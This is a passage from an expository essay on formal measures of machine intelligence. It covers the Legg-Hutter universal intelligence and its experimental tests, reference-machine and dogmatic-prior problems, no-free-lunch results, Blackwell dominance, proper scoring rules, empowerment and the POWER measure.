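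Legg and Veness compared six agents. The simplest chose actions at random, and another, called Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but did not use its observations. Three used forms of *Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward each action will lead to in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. After 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected, which from lowest to highest was the random agent, Freq, the three Q-learners in order of increasing sophistication, and MC-AIXI.

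In shorter episodes, the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, because its complex world model takes a long time to learn. The ranking therefore depended on the episode length, which the experimenters chose. Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols from 2 to 20 and swapped the order of observations and rewards, but neither change altered the results qualitatively. Letting MC-AIXI search more before each action consistently raised its score.

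Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting as environments, and they could not understand many with thirty. Schaul and colleagues propose sampling games instead, because games are easy to evaluate and interest many people. They would also let each agent practice first and decide when to start the scored attempts. The test would then not penalize agents for exploring, a penalty that may partly explain why MC-AIXI did worse in short episodes.

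### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to a Q-learning program and 20 people, all staff or PhD students from a university department. The player moves between cells on a screen, along with two figures called Good and Evil. Good leaves rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves penalties, but the player does not know at first which is which. Both figures repeat a fixed sequence of moves, so a player who works out the sequence can follow Good and avoid Evil. The test had seven exercises, with three to nine cells each and 350 moves in total. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0.

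The program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both tended to do worse when the figures' moves were more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered Q-learning not very intelligent, so they decided that the test was not general enough, rather than that the program was as intelligent as a person. They had also given the program some advantages, such as choosing the best of 400 combinations of settings in advance. They mostly blamed the weighting of environments by simplicity, which they thought left too little room for rich interaction, social skills and knowledge that builds up over time.

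Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, add that people could not use what they learned in one exercise to help them in the next. They also criticize Υ as a basis for tests because an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time, and because many environments give the same rewards whatever an agent does and so cannot be used to tell agents apart.

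Legg and Veness suspect that the program did well because the patterns were simple and random, which suits algorithms better than people. They also note that the test differed greatly from Υ because its environments were not drawn from a full programming language. The experimenters had also fixed the seven sizes in advance. The result is therefore weak evidence against Υ, but it does show that a test can become harder for both people and machines as complexity rises, as it should, and still not rank them the way its designers expect.

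It is hard to say what would validate such a test. Insa Cabrera's (2011) master's thesis on the same project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, set out to check whether the measured difference between humans and the program matched the expected real difference. Legg and Veness trusted AIQ partly because it ranked the agents as they expected, and the other team distrusted its own test because it did not. In both cases, the researchers judged the measure by their existing opinion of which agents were more intelligent. They cannot use Υ to correct such opinions if they accept its results only when the two agree. Perhaps the other team's test was right, and people really are no better than Q-learning at following two symbols around a screen.

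### An agent that does not want the reward

All these scores assume that the agent is trying to collect reward. Suppose a robot only wants to see new things, and its environment has two rooms. One has a button that gives a reward, and the other has a window with a constantly changing view. The robot quickly works out what the button does, then spends all its time at the window. It collects no reward, so it gets the same score as a robot that never discovered the button.

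The robot would score very well in environments that reward seeing new things. But Υ combines these environments with all the others, so the robot's score depends heavily on how often the rewards happen to match its goal. Under AIQ, an agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way when they are reversed, so its gains in one run cancel its losses in the other. Its expected score is zero, the same as for random choice, however well it understands its environments.

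The robot has a goal, and anyone who knew the goal could see how skillfully the robot pursued it. It is therefore not one of the goalless agents whose intelligence Legg and Hutter call unobservable.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is somewhat artificial for the environment to issue rewards, since the human reward system is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot. However, an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they include this system in the environment to keep things simple.

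Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that environments do not give rewards, and that some states are merely better than others for an agent with particular goals. They also consider a "universal goal" absurd, because any action that served one part of it would harm another. Υ avoids this contradiction by placing the goals in separate environments, but only an agent that adopts whatever goal the rewards indicate can do well in most of them. A tester can therefore use rewards to represent a great many goals, but rewards do not make an agent give up the ends it already has.

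People also do not always want the reward on offer. Chen discusses the Stanford marshmallow experiment, which offered children more marshmallows if they were willing to wait. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait, so the test is a poor measure of that child's ability to plan. A person may also play a puzzle game for fun while an AI plays only for points. Comparing how much each player satisfies its own desires would be fairer, but nobody knows how to measure that in people. Chen concludes that assuming humans and AI all pursue the same external reward allows a fair comparison but ignores other aspects of intelligence.

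Some of Chen's other criticisms apply less well to Υ. Chen argues that measuring reward at every stage favors greedy agents, but Υ counts total reward, which is why the planner beats the greedy learners on the slide. Chen also objects that defining intelligence as success in many environments is too broad because it would include tardigrades, which survive freezing temperatures and high pressures. This objection may hold against the one-sentence definition, but a tardigrade that cannot learn which of two buttons gives reward would get a low Υ.

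Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from those predictions. This definition would give the robot credit for working out what the button does. Whether the robot benefited from knowing this depends on whose standard we use, because by its own standard it was right to go to the window.

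## How the choice of weights decides who counts as intelligent

Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. If every goal were weighted equally, every agent would get the same score.

### When every goal counts equally

Suppose a robot can order a pepperoni, cheese or pineapple pizza, and each pizza is worth either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign these values. Each pizza is worth 1 in four of them, so if all eight are equally likely, each pizza is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that always orders pepperoni therefore does as well on average as one that orders at random.

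The robot learns nothing about untried pizzas from the ones it has tried. If pepperoni is worth 1, four assignments remain possible, and cheese is worth 1 in two of them. But the robot can still gain by reordering a pizza that was worth 1. Over two orders, a robot that starts with pepperoni and switches only if it was worth 0 averages a total of 1.25, while one that always orders pepperoni averages 1. The no-free-lunch theorem for search methods excludes this gain by assuming that a method never tries the same thing twice.

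In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure, in which environments are machines that have a limited number of internal states and never return to an earlier one. For any state and any action the agent might take there, each machine that responds with one reward has a counterpart that differs only in responding with another. The agent acts the same way in both machines until it reaches that state, and it never reaches it twice, so every possible reward comes up equally often. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

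Hibbard points out that, according to current physics, the universe is also a finite machine that never repeats a state. The problem comes from the equal weights, which make the past useless for predicting the future. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favor environments where agents can learn from the past.

Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of problems, all search methods perform equally well on average only if the problems are equally likely and the set includes every way of shuffling each problem's values among its outcomes. Very few sets include all these shuffles, and the ones that matter in practice probably don't, so some methods are probably better than others on realistic problems. Which methods are better depends on the problems.

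*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that all methods also tie when their scores are averaged over every possible weighting, so a method that does especially well under some weightings must do correspondingly badly under the rest.

### Changing the reference machine

In the earlier example with three environments, agent B outscored agent A, 0.216 to 0.170, because B did better in the simplest one. If we swap the complexities of the first and third environments, the first takes 6 bits to describe and the third takes 2.

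| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2500 | 0.0156 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0156 | 0.2500 |

A's score rises to 0.288 and B's falls to 0.075, although neither agent behaves any differently.

Switching to a different reference machine can cause this kind of change. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it has a translator, so the switch lengthens the shortest description of an environment by at most the translator's length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states this as an *invariance theorem*: the complexity of the same thing differs by at most a constant between two universal machines.

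Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so even a change limited by a constant can be large. The swap above changed two complexities by 4 bits each, which multiplied one weight by 16 and divided the other by 16. A 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. If every complexity changed by the same number of bits, all the scores would be multiplied by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. But the theorem only limits the size of the changes, so one environment can become simpler while another becomes more complex.

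Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, usually avoid this problem. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the theorems they prove always hold for every universal machine. Rankings by Υ generally depend on which machine is used.

Hibbard shows that for any environment, one can build a machine that gives it a weight of one half and all the others together as little weight as one likes. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" produces the chosen environment, while every other useful program has to start with a long string of zeros. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outranks every agent that plays chess worse, however versatile.

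Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this sensitivity could be an advantage. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. That seems sensible, but somebody then has to decide which kind of intelligence to measure before using Υ to rank agents.

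### The dogmatic prior

AIXI gets the highest possible Υ, but only if it and the measure use the same reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that when the machines differ, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible.

One way to make AIXI score badly is to choose a reference machine that puts 99% of the weight on an environment designed against it. This environment gives no reward ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

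They also proved that any computable *policy*, any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, can score close to the maximum. The proof uses what they call a *dogmatic prior*. A *prior* is the set of weights an agent gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything. Suppose the policy is to order plain cheese pizza every night. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 0.5 to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent orders cheese, but gives zero reward forever once the agent orders anything else. The usual mixture gets a weight of only 0.005.

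An AIXI with this prior is about 99% sure that ordering pepperoni would mean no more rewards. Even if pepperoni brought the maximum reward in every other case, it would be worth less than 0.01 on average. AIXI therefore orders cheese as long as it expects more than 0.01 from cheese. While it orders only cheese, the dogmatic environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other, and AIXI never learns that pepperoni wouldn't end its rewards.

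By definition, no agent scores higher than this AIXI when the measure uses the same dogmatic weights. This AIXI orders cheese for as long as the designer of the prior likes, and later rewards count for little because Leike and Hutter discount them. The cheese policy therefore scores almost as high as AIXI. The same argument works for a policy of doing nothing. If a policy scores terribly on an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI whose dogmatic prior favors that policy scores close to the minimum on that machine.

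Leike and Hutter also found a way to give every agent the same score when only a fixed number of steps count. Suppose there are two possible actions. On their machine, every environment comes in many equally weighted versions, one for each set of steps at which the two actions could be swapped. Each action the agent takes is then equally likely to count as either one, so its choices don't affect its score.

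### Why prediction is different

AIXI extends a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. Solomonoff's method also gives more weight to shorter programs. When it predicts a sequence of ones and zeros that some program could generate, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine increases this limit only by a constant.

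A predictor sees the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly, so each mistake lowers the weight of the hypotheses behind it, and even a badly biased predictor eventually recovers. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that AIXI learns the value of its own policy but may never learn the value of actions it avoids.

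This can spoil even a prediction task if the agent cares about later rewards. Leike and Hutter imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit. With a dogmatic prior in favor of a policy that gets one bit in three right, AIXI does worse than random guessing. If it cares only about the next reward, threats about the future have no effect and it predicts well.

This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that prediction is more objective than steering, but the invariance has limits. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that the probabilities two of these predictors assign to what comes next can still differ by any factor. The number of extra mistakes, though constant, may also exceed the number of predictions anyone has time to make.

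One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a version of AIXI that explores enough for its average performance to eventually approach the best possible from the situation it has reached, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet this standard by walking into a trap where nothing it does matters. Exploration also addresses only the agent's own prior. It doesn't change the weights in Υ, which someone can still rig.

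### The reward-reversing twin

Leike and Hutter note that getting a very low Υ score is as hard as getting a very high one. AIXI's "twin sister", which plans just as well as AIXI but minimizes reward, gets the lowest score.

Alexander and Hutter make this relationship exact by allowing rewards between −1 and 1. An agent's twin does whatever the original would do if every reward had the opposite sign. In the coin game, suppose a right guess pays 1 and a wrong guess pays −1, and the reverse in the reversed game. The learner finds the guess that pays best, while its twin finds the one that pays worst. These are their long-run averages, ignoring the cost of experimenting:

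| Player | Ordinary game | Reversed game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Learner's twin | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always guesses 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the scores to cancel like this over all environments, each environment needs the same weight as its reversed version. Alexander and Hutter ensure this by requiring every program to begin with one of two keywords that specify whether positive numbers are rewards or punishments. They can adapt any reference machine this way as long as the data are suitably encoded. An agent and its twin then get opposite scores, and an agent that ignores rewards gets zero because it is its own twin. Even on a symmetric machine that strongly favors chess, Deep Blue would score zero, because it plays to win whether winning brings a reward or a punishment.

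The twin still seems competent. Someone guessing on a true-false test of 100 questions has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of getting them all wrong, so a person who gets every question wrong almost certainly knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter use a similar example to suggest ignoring the minus sign, which would give the twin the same score as the original. They say this would fit the orthogonality thesis better, but they don't choose between the two measures. They argue that the signed score measures performance and the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

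Ignoring the sign helps only an agent whose ends are exactly opposite to the rewarded ones. The robot that prefers the window still gets zero. Alexander and Hutter also describe an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each interaction, then pursues either reward or punishment with all its skill. It also scores zero, although it is as skillful as the original agent in every interaction.

If we knew that an agent's score was negative, we could make it perform well by reversing its rewards. But Alexander and Hutter show that for some symmetric machines, no program can work out the sign of every agent's score. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

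### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural and hope someone will find a better standard. One idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard machine. Requiring short translators would also not exclude every dogma. In the pizza example, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the favored policy, and doing nothing is a very simple policy.

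In 2010, Markus Müller tried to base the choice on the machines themselves, by giving more weight to those that others could easily simulate. He found that no stable set of weights exists. Averaging over all machines doesn't help much either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that it gives the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) deliberately chooses a reference machine that reflects human culture, a language model. In the exam, other models continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". To measure an item's difficulty, Hernández-Orallo looks for the hint that requires the fewest bits for the reference model to continue the sequence correctly. The number of bits depends on how improbable the hint is under the reference model and how much text the model generates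 to work out the answer. The exam uses complexity to measure an item's difficulty rather than to set its weight.

This seems to work fairly well, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success across twelve models. But Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and dominated by Western culture. The choice of reference model also still affects some rankings. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 could solve two thirds of items at a difficulty of 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could do so at 59. With Phi-4 as the reference, the figures were 59 for Haiku and 71 for Flash-Lite. The two references also approved different sets of items, which may explain part of the reversal.

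### Weighting by real-world goals

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, gives up the search for neutral weights. People and practical AI systems are somewhat general but also specialize in certain goals and surroundings, and Goertzel wants a measure that reflects this. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), also by Goertzel, gives the formula for what he calls *pragmatic general intelligence*:

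$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here *V* is how well agent π can be expected to achieve goal *g* in environment μ during the period *T*. The environment's weight is ν(μ), and the goal's weight in that environment is γ(*g*, μ). The factor τ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for the goal and 0 if it isn't. In a restaurant kitchen, cooking dinner within an hour might get a high weight, and arranging the forks by age almost none. Another version of the formula also accounts for the computing resources an agent uses.

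Υ combines the goal and the environment, while Goertzel separates them and tells the agent its goal. This difference matters even when all goals count equally. Suppose each of three pizzas is worth either 0 or 1. A robot that knows these values and can order any pizza scores 1 under seven of the eight possible assignments, but one that can only order pepperoni averages one half. The no-free-lunch tie therefore depends on agents not knowing what counts as success.

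Somebody still has to choose the weights ν and γ. Among the children near Kisumu, those who knew most about herbal medicines might rank highest if treating illness at home got most of the weight, and lower if schoolwork did. Goertzel outlines a way to estimate scores by observing real systems in real environments. But observation can at most show how often people pursue a goal, not how much that goal should count.

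Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, question whether any weights make sense. Using weights assumes that one can compare success in different environments and combine it into a single score. The people they call pluralists deny this. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists see no reason to rank the ant's method against navigation by landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that this view has a drawback, because if every strategy that works in its own setting is intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

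### Averaging is only one criterion

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that averaging is just one way to evaluate choices when the true environment is unknown. *Maximin* picks the choice with the best worst-case outcome. *Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best one available in each possible environment, and picks the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. Decision theory does not rank any of these criteria as more intelligent than the others.

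We can see how much this matters by returning to the three environments with their original weights and adding an agent C that earns 0.45 in each.

| Agent | Weighted sum | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.170 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| B | **0.216** | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.148 | **0.45** | 0.45 |

B wins by the weighted sum, C by maximin and A by minimax regret.

Dominitz and Manski also reject Occam's razor as a source of weights because they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. This is a good objection if the weights are meant as probabilities. Legg and Hutter could answer that they use the weights to reward a way of reasoning, but then the weights depend on a judgment about which reasoning deserves reward. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable in a sum like Υ because, as Hibbard notes, the weights must approach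 zero as complexity increases.

The other two criteria need no weights, but they cannot rank agents if every computable environment is included. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst reward is zero. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards only a long sequence of actions that this agent is very unlikely to take, so every agent's maximum regret is as high as it can be.

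Either criterion produces a ranking only if somebody leaves some environments out, which has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. Dominitz and Manski see intelligence itself as largely the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, neither too narrow nor too wide, though they admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

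## Being better whatever the goal: dominance and its limits

All the rankings so far depend on the choice of goals and the weight given to each. *Dominance* compares agents without using weights. One agent dominates another over a set of goals if it does at least as well under every goal in the set and better under at least one. People who disagree about how much each goal matters can still agree that the dominant agent is more capable. If the set contains only the ordinary and reversed coin games, the learner dominates both stubborn players in the long run.

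### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Suppose a weather station announces rain or no rain and is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. A neighbor rolls a die and repeats the station's announcement, but reverses it if the die shows a six. The neighbor is right with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 70%.

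Nobody has a reason to prefer the neighbor's forecast to the station's, whatever they want to use it for. The neighbor's forecast is a *garbling* of the station's, meaning a copy with random noise added. Anyone who hears the station can add the same kind of noise by rolling a die, and so can do whatever the neighbor's listeners do.

Blackwell proved that every decision maker does at least as well on average with source P as with source Q, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs, if and only if Q is a garbling of P (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

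The die shows why a garbling is never better. The other half of the theorem is harder, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof. We can describe each way of using a source by the probability of each action in each kind of weather. If Q is not a garbling of P, then some way of using Q has no equivalent with P. The ways of using P form a convex set, because a person can toss a coin to choose between any two of them. A flat surface therefore separates that set from this way of using Q. Taking the coefficients of the surface as payoffs gives a decision in which Q is better than P.

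This is a very strong sense of "better", but it applies to information, not skill. Suppose a radiologist writes a report based only on an X-ray. The report is a garbling of the X-ray, so by Blackwell's theorem nobody should prefer it. Most patients would, though, because they cannot read X-rays. The theorem assumes that decision makers know exactly how each source relates to the facts and always make the best use of it, so it leaves out the radiologist's skill at interpreting X-rays.

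It also gives a perfect score to a weather station that is always wrong, because listeners can reverse every announcement. A person who gets every question wrong on a true-false test also scores perfectly, for the same reason.

### When neither test dominates

For many pairs of sources, neither is better for every goal. Suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 people are ill. Test X catches every case but gives a false alarm for 200 of the healthy people. Test Y never gives a false alarm but misses 200 of the ill.

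If a missed case costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $100, relying on X costs $20,000 and relying on Y costs $200,000. A doctor who has only Y should ignore it and treat everyone, which costs $50,000, still more than relying on X. If we swap the two costs, relying on Y costs $20,000 and using X costs at least $50,000. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's ordering, which is only partial, does not rank them.

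One could loosen the ordering so that it ranks more pairs. Garbling a test multiplies its table of probabilities by a matrix with no negative entries and columns that each add up to 1. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies an ordering that allows any matrix. Under this rule, one can turn X into Y and Y into X, so the two tests tie, which doesn't help a doctor who knows how harmful each kind of mistake is.

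### Every policy is Pareto optimal

With a large enough set of goals, no player dominates another. Suppose we add a third version of the coin game that pays 50 cents a round until the player guesses anything other than 1, and then never pays again. The player who always guesses 1 keeps earning, but the learner tries another guess early on and earns nothing from then on, so it no longer dominates.

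An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the set includes all computable environments. Their proof uses the same trick as the third coin game. Suppose a challenger does better than some policy in one environment. Then the two must first act differently in some situation. One can build another environment that leads both to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the policy's action and no reward forever if it takes any other. The challenger does worse there, so it does not dominate the policy.

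Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. This is now little reason to favor AIXI, because an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal too. Excluding complicated environments doesn't change this much. Leike and Hutter point out that the environments in their proof need only a finite number of internal states, so their result also holds for much smaller sets of environments.

Few people care about a game that rewards only players who have always guessed 1, but leaving it out, again, gives some goals a weight of zero.

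### Which sets of goals restore a ranking

A little agreement about ends can be enough to settle which test is better. In the town where half the people are ill, everyone who thinks a missed case is worse than a false alarm should prefer test X, whether they think it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

They do have to agree roughly on the facts. If only 10% of people are ill, X gives 360 false alarms per 1,000 people and Y misses 40 cases. Then X is better only if a missed case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the two people would disagree about which test to use.

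Leike and Hutter mention a much larger set of environments in which some agents do well everywhere. In an *ergodic* environment, an agent can always get back to any situation it has left, so no mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent considers only ergodic environments in which it can see the complete current state, and it plans further ahead as time goes on. Its performance then approaches the best possible in all of these environments, as long as its prior rules none of them out. No agent can beat it in the long run, and any agent that never changes its behavior does worse than it in at least some of these environments.

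The third coin game is not ergodic because a wrong guess ends the payments forever. But removing such traps from the world isn't enough if an agent with a dogmatic prior still believes in them.

This ranking doesn't account for how long learning takes, so an agent that needs a century ties with one that needs a minute. It also leaves out every task in which a mistake can be fatal, including many of the tasks people would want a capable agent to handle.

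### Prediction and compression

Prediction and compression seem to be better candidates for a competence that doesn't depend on goals, because changing the reference machine adds only a constant number of errors or bits.

Prediction and compression are closely related because an efficient code uses short descriptions for likely outcomes. An outcome with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. If a program compresses a long record of outcomes using a forecaster's probabilities, the length of the file is almost exactly the forecaster's total logarithmic score. Better forecasts produce a smaller file, and its size doesn't depend on who reads it or why.

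But reasonable ways of scoring forecasts can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose it rains on four days in a row. Carol gave rain a 90% chance on the first three days and a 2% chance on the fourth, while Dan said 50% every day. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better, and Carol narrowly wins by 0.248 to 0.250. The *log score* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is again better, but Carol loses by 1.06 to 0.69. Recording the four days' weather with a code based on her forecasts would take about 6.1 bits, compared with 4 for a code based on Dan's.

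Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting exactly what they believe. We therefore can't choose between them by asking which one rewards honesty.

The statistician Mark Schervish explained where the disagreement comes from in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). He proved that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average over simple decisions about whether to act, such as whether to carry an umbrella. If getting wet is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, it makes sense to take one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. People who weigh those harms differently have different thresholds. A score adds up the losses from mistakes across thresholds, with some weight for each.

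| Takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above | Wet days using Carol's forecasts | Wet days using Dan's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2% and 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Between 50% and 90% | 1 | 4 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 4 |

People who hate getting wet should prefer Dan, and those who hate carrying umbrellas should prefer Carol. Neither forecaster dominates. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). A threshold of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This is why Carol's 2% forecast hurts her so much more on the log score. (These weights assume that the costs of the two possible mistakes add up to the same amount in every decision, which is a further choice about how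 to compare one person's losses with another's.)

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the log weights in a simulated betting game. For a rule that averages forecasts, the avoidable losses summed over every threshold came to 0.0891 bits per round, the same as the shortfall in the bets themselves.

The economist Reinhard Selten said that using the log score implies a "value judgment" that small differences between small probabilities are very serious, and that giving zero probability to something that then happens is unforgivable. He found this judgment unacceptable. It makes sense for compression, because a code that reserves no description for an outcome cannot record it. But the goal there is to save storage space, and someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may not share that goal.

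The choice of scoring rule affects real rankings. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sources of daily forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but lost on the log score. Trinity got 0.587, while the Korean agency got infinity, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happened.

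Medical researchers often grade a test by how frequently it gives an ill person a higher risk score than a healthy one. Calculating this measure, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require specifying any costs. But according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that for well-calibrated predictions, using it amounts to weighting different costs in an undesirable way.

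Sometimes one forecaster is better for everybody. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the average loss from each forecaster's mistakes at every threshold. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration is below the Korean agency's throughout, so the American forecasts had the lower loss for anyone facing a decision of this kind on those days. They must therefore also do better on every proper score. This comparison is goal-free, and it is much more demanding than a better average. It also assumes that people take the forecasts at face value, so unlike Blackwell's ordering it penalizes a forecaster who is always wrong.

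### Empowerment

Another approach measures how much an agent can affect, regardless of what it wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, start from the observation that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello likewise improved their strategy when they learned to value having many possible moves.

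*Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later observations:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here *Aⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and *I* is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits one learns about either by observing the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and notice. A robot that can phone a restaurant selling 1,000 kinds of pizza has about 10 bits of empowerment, and one whose restaurant sells only two kinds has 1 bit.

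Empowerment measures the robot's position, not its skill. A robot that orders well and one that orders at random have the same empowerment if they have the same phone, menu and sensors. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) makes the same distinction, noting that empowerment concerns the actions an agent could take and not the ones it actually takes.

More empowerment isn't always more useful, either. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment even if it does the animal no good.

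In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a more extreme case. A person has four possible goals and three turns. In one setup, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing on each turn, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't affect any of the goals. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach whichever goal they choose, which gives only 3.7 bits. An assistant trying to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the first setup.

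They deliberately chose an example unfavorable to empowerment. They also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence was wasted. Even in these situations, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a quantity based on how reliably the person could reach the goals was only 0.58.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals back in. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

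$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbf{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

For each reward function *R*, *V*\* is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't control, and averages the result over the distribution 𝒟 of reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1.

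Suppose an agent has to pick one pizza from a menu and will then eat it every night. The reward for each pizza is a random number between 0 and 1. With one pizza on the menu, POWER is 1/2. With two it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers, and with three it is 3/4.

States with more options have more POWER here, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If only one state ever gives a reward, that state has the most POWER even if it is a dead end. They therefore consider what happens when the rewards are shuffled among the states. If one state offers a copy of everything another state offers, and perhaps more, it has at least as much POWER under most shuffles. This is weaker than dominance because the other state may have more POWER under some shuffles.

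POWER is defined for an agent that already knows the rewards and acts perfectly, so the no-free-lunch tie doesn't arise. It compares states only by what each makes possible.

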